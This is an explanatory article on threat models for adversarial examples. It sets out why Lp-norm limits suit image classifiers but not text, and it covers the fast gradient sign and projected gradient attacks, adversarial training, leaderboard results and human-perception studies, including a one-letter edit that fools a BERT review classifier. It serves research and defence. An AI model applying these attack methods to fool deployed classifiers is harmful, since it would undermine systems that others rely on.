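# Lp-norm threat models for image classifiers and why they do not carry over to text

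## What a threat model specifies, and how pictures and sentences reach a classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label a photograph with the animal it shows, or a film review as favourable or unfavourable. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers were fooling simple spam filters with adversarial examples by 2004. The subject grew quickly only after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks for recognising images had the same weakness.

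In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave a photograph of a panda to the image classifier GoogLeNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They chose each direction using the network's gradient, which measures how its error responds to each pixel value. The new image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

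Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a counterpart in text in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They attacked a version of BERT, a language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but the label changed to positive when "film" became "films". Readers can see the extra letter when they compare the two sentences, and can tell from either one that the reviewer disliked the film.

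### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Both cases fit the narrow definition, which comes from the early image work. Goodfellow and colleagues defined adversarial examples as examples from a dataset with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The perturbation is the difference between the original and the attacker's version.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post that Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, defines adversarial examples more broadly, as any inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Such an input need not be a slightly changed version of an original. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper. He prefers the broad definition but acknowledges that the field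 has no standard one. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which counts because he looked for a setting that would fool the model, even though he perturbed nothing.

The broad definition also uses the correct answer, rather than human perception, as the standard for measuring errors, because people fall for optical illusions too. It counts failed attempts to fool the model as adversarial examples. Otherwise, as Goodfellow points out, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

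The two definitions classify hidden voice commands differently. These are noises that people cannot understand but that speech-recognition software transcribes as instructions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that strictly speaking these are not adversarial examples, because they resemble no original input. They clearly are adversarial examples under the broad definition. NIST's glossary entry falls between the two, because it requires a modified input and a resulting error but does not limit the size of the modification.

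### Goal, knowledge and permitted actions

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence cannot be tested scientifically without one. If its designers claim only that it is "robust", either no experiment could contradict them or a trivial one does, because an attacker with no limits can replace the picture with one of something else.

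An attacker's **goal** can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give one particular wrong label. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with a face-recognition system at the door of a secure building. An intruder needs the system to identify them as someone with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help. The panda attack was untargeted because it pushed the image away from "panda" without aiming at "gibbon". With only two labels, as in the film reviews, the distinction disappears. With a thousand labels, some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest and the hardest.

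**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. The panda attack was white-box because it used the network's gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. The search that found "films" works this way. Goodfellow notes that papers use "black-box" for quite different levels of access, and that it matters whether the attacker may send test inputs and whether the model returns probabilities or just a label.

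Keeping a model's internals secret also gives limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and send the resulting adversarial inputs to the target, which often misclassifies them too. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known.

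A threat model also specifies whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can train on the inputs it produces and usually defeats the attack. Most research on defences assumes the order that is harder for the defender, in which the defender fixes a model and the attacker then studies it.

**Permitted actions.** Nearly all the differences between images and text lie in this third part. The usual rule for images starts from an original input x and lets the attacker submit any x′ that satisfies

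$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

where D is some measure of distance and ε is a fixed limit. The reasoning is that a small enough change cannot alter the correct label, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong. Other tasks call for other rules. Someone disguising a malicious program has no reason to keep it close to any original, as long as it still runs and does its damage.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

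A greyscale picture reaches a classifier as a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one entry per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, so one that measures 224 pixels by 224 is a list of 150,528 numbers. Subtracting the original from the attacker's version, entry by entry, gives the perturbation δ. The Lp norms are a family of measures of its size:

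$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 2 gives ordinary length, the square root of the summed squares. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm is the largest single change. L0 is a norm in name only, since the formula breaks down at p = 0; by convention it means the number of entries that changed.

Take a picture of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and two ways of altering it.

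| Attacker's version | Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: (0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | √0.04 = 0.2 | 0.1 |

Version A changes two of the image's four pixels a lot, and version B changes all four a little. A is the smaller perturbation under L0, but B is smaller under L2 and L∞.

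A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original, in a given norm, is at most ε. Under L∞ with ε = 0.1, the ball around the four-pixel picture contains every version in which the first pixel lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the second between 0.4 and 0.6, and so on. This ball just includes B but excludes A, while an L0 ball with a limit of 2 includes A but excludes B. Researchers adopted the rule largely because a program can check it and can give every input in the ball the original's label without asking a person.

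Once the ball is defined, there are two common ways to score a model. One fixes ε and looks for the input in the ball on which the model does worst. The other looks for the nearest input that the model gets wrong and reports how far away it is. Both usually take too much computation to solve exactly, as Carlini and colleagues explain, so in practice researchers run the best attack they have, which may find nothing only because it is weak.

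Their guidelines also show how closely a result depends on its threat model. Suppose a paper claims that its defence withstands perturbations of L2 norm up to 1.5, and someone defeats the defence with perturbations of L∞ norm below 0.1. That finding is useful, but it does not refute the claim, which concerned a different set of inputs. The same caution applies to attack success rates, the share of correctly handled inputs for which an attack finds a version that fools the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models.

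### Sentences as tokens

A language model uses a finite list of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A program cuts the sentence into tokens from the list, then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the token inside the model. If the list holds whole words, "Skip the film" becomes three tokens and then three vectors. Everything after the look-up is arithmetic on real numbers, much as in an image classifier.

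An attacker has more freedom over the numbers that reach an image classifier than over those that reach a text classifier. Image files record only a limited number of brightness levels (256 in the common 8-bit format), but the steps are so fine that researchers treat pixel values as continuous, and any list of numbers between 0 and 1 is a picture, even if it shows only static. Embeddings are also lists of numbers, but only finitely many of them belong to a token. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, note that a small change to a word's embedding may produce a vector that matches no word, and that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences.

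Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) does apply directly to text. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from "film" to "films" is 1, a single insertion. Morris and colleagues use a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show ways of altering a sentence. Changing "summer's" to "5umm3r's" takes two substitutions, s to 5 and e to 3, so the distance is 2. Changing it to "winter's" takes four. If the unit is the word instead of the character, both changes have distance 1, so a limit on edit distance has to specify the unit.

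### Five kinds of permitted action

A distance limit is only one way to restrict an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by whether they must start from a given input and by what conditions the result must meet.

| Permitted action | Starting point | What must be true of the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
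| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person comparing it with the original cannot tell the two apart | An attacker changes only the lowest-order bit of each pixel in a photograph |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still carries the original content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | A person who sees only this version takes it for a genuine input | A harmless-sounding voicemail makes a voice assistant place an order |
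| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries a certain kind of content or does a certain job | A spammer composes an advertisement that the filter lets through |
| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | A thief holds up whatever will unlock a stolen phone's face scanner |

The first example is real: Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier, Inception v3, with changes of exactly that size.

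A content-preserving attack on a photograph of a cat must leave that cat recognisable, while a content-constrained attack may use any cat. The constraints can also depend on who sees or hears the input. Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they will tolerate a thick border or a crooked picture. The voice-assistant attack needs to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room, and in an empty house it becomes unconstrained. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits, such as what a person can do with make-up or a mask, as a separate constraint that can apply to any row.

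The altered film review does not belong in the first row, because comparing it with the original reveals the extra letter. It arguably fits the second, since the reviewer's opinion is unchanged, and perhaps the third, since people do write "films" by mistake. The norm ball has no row of its own, but Gilmer and colleagues place it nearest to indistinguishable perturbation, reasoning that if ε is small enough, nobody can tell the pictures inside the ball from the original.

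## The case for limiting attackers to small pixel changes

Researchers first measured adversarial changes to images to test an assumption common among people who trained image networks, that a network which labelled a photograph correctly would also label any near-identical photograph correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that this assumption failed for every network and every picture they tried.

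### Searching for the smallest change

Their method starts from an image x of n numbers and a wrong label l that the experimenter picks in advance. If f is the classifier, the task is to find the perturbation r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The goal is to find the picture closest to x in the L2 norm among all the pictures that the network labels l. A constraint on the search ensures that the answer is still a picture.

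An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising a sum instead, with the same limits on the pixel values:

$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l)$$

The loss falls as the network gets closer to classifying the image as l, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. For any given c, an optimisation routine called L-BFGS uses the network's gradients to find a low value of the sum of the loss and the weighted size. The experimenter repeats this for different values of c and keeps the smallest change that still produces the label l.

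Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The average distortion across 64 images was 0.0065, measured as a root mean square (the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of its number of entries). On a scale from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They randomly selected the examples they published, and AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in them "ostrich".

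Random noise does far less damage than optimised changes. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, optimised changes with a distortion of about 0.06 cut accuracy to 0% for both a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to people, yet 51% of them still got the right label. Someone who tested a network only by adding noise would therefore wrongly conclude that it was very stable.

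Szegedy and colleagues also checked whether the weakness resulted from one network's particular training. They trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, built adversarial examples against a network trained on one half, and scaled the changes up to a distortion of 0.1. A network trained on the other half got 43% of these examples wrong, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size. The two networks shared no training images, so the errors must have come from something else they had in common.

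### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed what that something was, and in doing so gave an argument for measuring changes with L∞ instead of L2. Their argument begins with how cameras store pictures. An 8-bit image file discards any difference in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If two versions of a scene differ by less than that at every pixel, the difference is beneath the precision of the data, and a classifier has no good reason to label them differently. The condition applies to each pixel separately, so the natural way to write it is as a limit on the largest single change:

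$$\|\eta\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where η is the perturbation and ε is small enough for the sensor or the file format to discard.

Even very simple classifiers violate this condition, and a few lines of algebra show why. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Write w for the list of weights. When an attacker adds η to the input, the score becomes

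$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

The attacker controls only the last term. If no entry of η may exceed ε, the most effective choice is to move every input number by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Every coordinate then pushes the score the same way. With n coordinates whose weights have an average size of m, the total shift is

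$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The L∞ size of the change is ε regardless of the number of coordinates, n, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 coordinates. If the average weight has size 0.01, moving every coordinate by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a shift from −2.95 to +2.95 raises that probability from 5% to 95%. The L2 size of the change is √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.5, which is smaller than the L2 change from switching three coordinates from 0 to 1.

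The same sum explains why random noise is so harmless. If each coordinate moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.015 instead of 5.9, nearly four hundred times smaller.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. Near a given picture, the gradient of the network's error can therefore stand in for the weights. This gives the **fast gradient sign method**:

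$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. The attack computes one gradient and takes one step, with no search at all. It is the method behind the panda that became a gibbon, and it works on quite different models. (CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". A maxout network is a type of deep network.)

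| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled pixel values | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST limit of 0.25 is about 64 times the smallest difference an 8-bit file can record, so the argument from sensors cannot justify it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that each MNIST pixel roughly records either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the digits after changes of this size. This claim is weaker than the sensor argument because it allows visible changes that leave the digit legible, not just changes that nobody could detect. Later papers kept the norm ball for both kinds of change, and it isn't always clear which kind a given ε is meant to cover.

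The linear account has proved more useful for designing attacks than for fully explaining adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call their origin mysterious and propose a geometric cause. They generated pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions those pictures vary in. They found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the pictures that a network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, one of them is bound to lie close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower counts, which fits this explanation.

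### Three standard measures

By 2016 different groups were measuring attacks in different norms. Szegedy and colleagues had used L2, Goodfellow and colleagues had used L∞, and Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had argued for L0. Carlini and Wagner described all three norms and built a separate attack for each, and these norms have remained the standard measures. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner used L0 to count changed pixels, so changing one of a pixel's three colour values counts the same as changing all three.

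Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. It involves training a network, recording the probabilities it gives to every label for each training image, and training a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. Tests with earlier attacks had suggested that this cut the attacker's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms. Because the defence came with claims about specific norms, they could refute those claims directly.

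Carlini and Wagner used the L0, L2 and L∞ norms because earlier work had suggested that Lp norms approximate perceived difference reasonably well, most papers already used one of the three, and advocates of distillation had claimed it was secure under two of them. They wrote, "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity," and left the search for a better one to future work.

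### Training against the worst case

Defenders can use a norm ball to train a classifier as well as to measure its robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with adversarial training. They gave half the weight in training to the original images and half to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, recomputing the alterations as the network changed. On MNIST, a maxout network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the benefit came from how the directions of the changes were chosen. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

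The weak point was the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when ε is large, a network trained on one-step attacks adapts to the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and has no resistance to an attacker who takes several steps. They proposed to start from the guarantee a defender wants and to derive the training method from it. Their objective is

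$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The set S contains every permitted perturbation, which in the paper's experiments meant an L∞ ball. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the δ in S that makes the network's loss L as large as possible. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small, averaged over images x and their labels y. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no attack, known or not yet invented, can fool the network with a permitted change to that image.

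To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Pick a random point in the ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every number in the picture by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any number that has left the ball back to the nearest permitted value.
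5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the pulling back, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the maximum change ε is 8 and the step size α is 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker can therefore move a colour value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start is 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which is cut back to 128. Training then updates the network's parameters on the altered picture as if it were an ordinary training image.

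The guarantee depends on how well the attack finds the maximum loss in the ball, and a gradient-based search can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart in the ball but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

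The results were far better on digits than on photographs. With ε at 0.3, the MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean photographs and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean photographs with ordinary training, so training against attacks made the network more robust but less accurate on clean photographs. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture to the same class.

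Mądry and colleagues said that the set of permitted perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, and they took the L∞ ball as a natural choice because others had studied it. They called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for research.

### What defenders gain from the norm ball

The main advantage of the norm ball is that researchers don't have to label new images, because every image inside it takes the label of the dataset image at the centre. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and they concede that it is hard to evaluate a model automatically on images outside these balls. Researchers can use it to generate as many test cases as they want from a few thousand labelled photographs.

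We can safely assume that a changed image keeps the original's label only while ε is small. Uri Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, which no classifier could label correctly.

Defences can be scored automatically because a small pixel change is assumed to leave an image's correct label unchanged. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some using the model's gradients and some only its outputs. Its maintainers started it because there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and little agreement on which defences worked. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes four defences, published in 2019 and 2020, that classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly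 but less than 1.4% of attacked ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Carlini and his co-authors had by 2018 shown 18 defences to be weaker than first reported.

Gilmer and colleagues draw a less favourable lesson from the same history, that the rules are easy to state but scoring a defence correctly under them has often taken several rounds of claim and refutation. Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method does it efficiently for every network, so a published score stands only until somebody finds a better attack.

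Mathematical proof offers a way out of that cycle, but it needs an exactly defined set of inputs. Szegedy and colleagues sketched an early version. Each layer of a network can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how far a small change at the input can move the output. If the product is small enough, no adversarial example exists within a given distance. For AlexNet, the factors they calculated for the eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, far too large for a useful guarantee. Later methods give much tighter limits. One small verified network on RobustBench is proven correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images for pixel changes of up to 8/255, and it still labels 32.64% correctly when attacked with AutoAttack. Its true accuracy under changes of that size must lie between those two figures. The drawback is that it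 labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Nobody could write such a proof for "all pictures that look the same to a person" without first replacing that phrase with a formula.

Defenders of the norm ball can also argue that it sets a minimum standard. An attacker who may make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails against the weaker attacker will fail against the stronger one. Gilmer and colleagues accept this principle and use it to catch faulty experiments. If a defence scores higher against an attacker with more freedom, the experimenters ran the stronger attack badly. But a model that withstands small changes can still fail against other attacks. If its defence has raised its error rate on unaltered pictures, an attacker can submit those until the model misclassifies one. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper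 itself, arguing that an attacker cares less about how common errors are than about whether they are easy to find and repeat. It is also unclear whether real attackers need to hide their changes.

The case for norm balls does not depend on real attackers staying inside them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the Lp problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems. Mądry and colleagues similarly called robustness against well-defined attackers a "stepping stone". On this view, the Lp problem should be judged by whether progress on it carries over to other problems.

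Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that research on small pixel changes had not led to broader robustness. The best defences were trained directly for the kind of robustness being measured, and they seemed not to help under other threat models. One experiment used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its own L∞ limit. Altering only background pixels, which left the digit clear, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. RobustBench's maintainers are more positive. They cite papers in which Lp-robust training helped with kinds of perturbation absent from training, reusing a network for new tasks, and interpreting what networks learn. The evidence supports these partial benefits, but not the original hope that solving the toy problem of small pixel changes would largely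 solve the rest.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and that the attacks cannot push to a wrong label within the ball. The table below gives the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench by year of publication, as of April 2026, with L∞ changes limited to 8/255. No model from 2022 beat the previous year's best.

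| Year | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 (the network of Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress, and accuracy on clean images has risen along with robustness. But it has been slow for a problem with ten classes and tiny images, and the record dates from 2024.

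*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the best robust accuracy on ImageNet is 62.12%, with 78.80% on clean images. The limit on pixel changes is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The robust accuracy figure may be too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. Adding MeanSparse to the CIFAR-10 record holder raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but a stronger attack brought it down to 73.10%, below the original model's score.

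Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture. The most robust of them was 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current CIFAR-10 robustness record. They trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To see how much further the same approach could go, they used many smaller runs to estimate how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of the data. They estimated that robustness levels off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000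 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also only about 90%. They showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and in some cases the people rejected the original label too, because the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show. They estimate that this happens with roughly one attacked image in ten. A change within the limit that the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses can therefore sometimes change a picture's correct label.

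## The case against norms as a measure of likeness between pictures

A norm can fail to match what people see in two ways, which *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes as failures of necessity and sufficiency. Closeness is necessary for likeness if every picture that looks like the original lies within the limit ε. When this condition fails, attackers can use look-alike pictures that the defence does not cover. Closeness is sufficient if every picture within the limit looks like the original. When that fails, defenders may train a network to keep a label that no longer fits the picture, as happened with some of the altered photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people.

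### Alike but far apart

People hardly notice when a photograph moves sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most pictures this is a large change in any Lp norm. In a 32-by-32 greyscale picture whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the boundary by one column switches 32 pixels between 0 and 1. The change measures 32 in L0, √32 (about 5.7) in L2, and 1 in L∞. No two pictures can be further apart than 1 in L∞, so an L∞ ball around the original that includes the shifted picture includes every possible picture.

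Attackers can fool classifiers with slight rotations and shifts, which produce large Lp distances. Logan Engstrom and colleagues used them on small colour photographs to make networks mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. Sharif and colleagues measured the distance between the original and altered versions of those two pictures. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 (the maximum is 55.43), and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) cites the same attack as evidence that defending against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations. Realistic changes of colour also produce large Lp distances, according to *TaFD* (2026), a paper on defending against several kinds of attack at once.

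### Equally far but not equally alike

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by the image-quality researchers Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik showing pictures that are all the same L2 distance from a reference picture but differ greatly in how similar they look to it. Changing ε does not solve this problem, because some pictures at exactly distance ε are obviously different from the original, while others take a long time to tell apart from it.

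The L2 norm does not depend on where in the picture the changes fall. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, a change of 19 moves each value by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that ignores all changes of this size will therefore give the goldfinch and pineapple pictures the same label.

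Goodfellow used a similar comparison to argue for L∞. He found a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 in MNIST that are 3.21 apart in L2. Moving all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, so by that measure the 7 is closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. In L∞ the order is reversed, because the 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 at some pixel and the noisy copy differs by 0.3. This is a good reason to prefer L∞ to L2 for digits. But an attacker doesn't have to reproduce another digit from the dataset, since a grey stroke may be enough to make people read a different digit.

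### Testing the limits on people

Sharif and colleagues tested whether closeness in a norm is enough to make two pictures look alike. They asked 399 people in the United States to label small pictures, choosing from ten labels, and ran one study for each of the three standard norms. Each participant saw one of three sets: unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool a network, or pictures altered by a similar amount, but to fool people as well. If people who see the altered picture give it a different label from people who see the original, the two pictures cannot look alike.

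For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. For L2 and L∞, a program searched for misleading pictures at a fixed distance from the original. It used SSIM, a formula that compares the structure of two pictures, to make the result look either more or less like the original.

| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct when altered to fool the network | Correct when altered to fool people too |
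|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, so most of them were reading a different digit rather than guessing.

Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows what the limits allow, not what published attacks usually produce, and that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. Their L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the problem is smaller at 8/255 but remains.

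### When the right answer changes and the network's does not

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such failures inside the norm ball, and the same five researchers extended the work in the 2020 paper. They call the inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. If f is the classifier and O(x) is the label people give to x, the altered picture x* must satisfy

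$$\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x)$$

and people must still recognise it as belonging to some class. A classifier that calls every picture a cat is an extreme case. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust on pictures of cats, but it is useless.

The researchers make their examples without using the network under attack. They might start with an 8 and search the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. If the match is a 3, the L0 attack groups the pixels that differ into clusters and looks for the few clusters that turn the 8 into a 3. Successful L0 changes altered about 26 pixels on average. The L∞ attack moves each pixel towards the 3 by at most ε.

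Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Tramèr and colleagues checked how often networks agreed with people on the pictures whose label had changed. The robust network in this table is the one Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

| Change to the digit | Attacks that changed people's label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Robust network agrees with people |
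|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the middle row tests the robust network within the limit it was trained for, and it covers few pictures. The contrast was also smaller in the 2019 paper, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 changes and none of the L∞ changes, about the same as the robust one. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits.

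They also attacked a network with certified robustness. Its designers had proved that it gives at least 87% of MNIST test images their original label under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters a picture's correct label.

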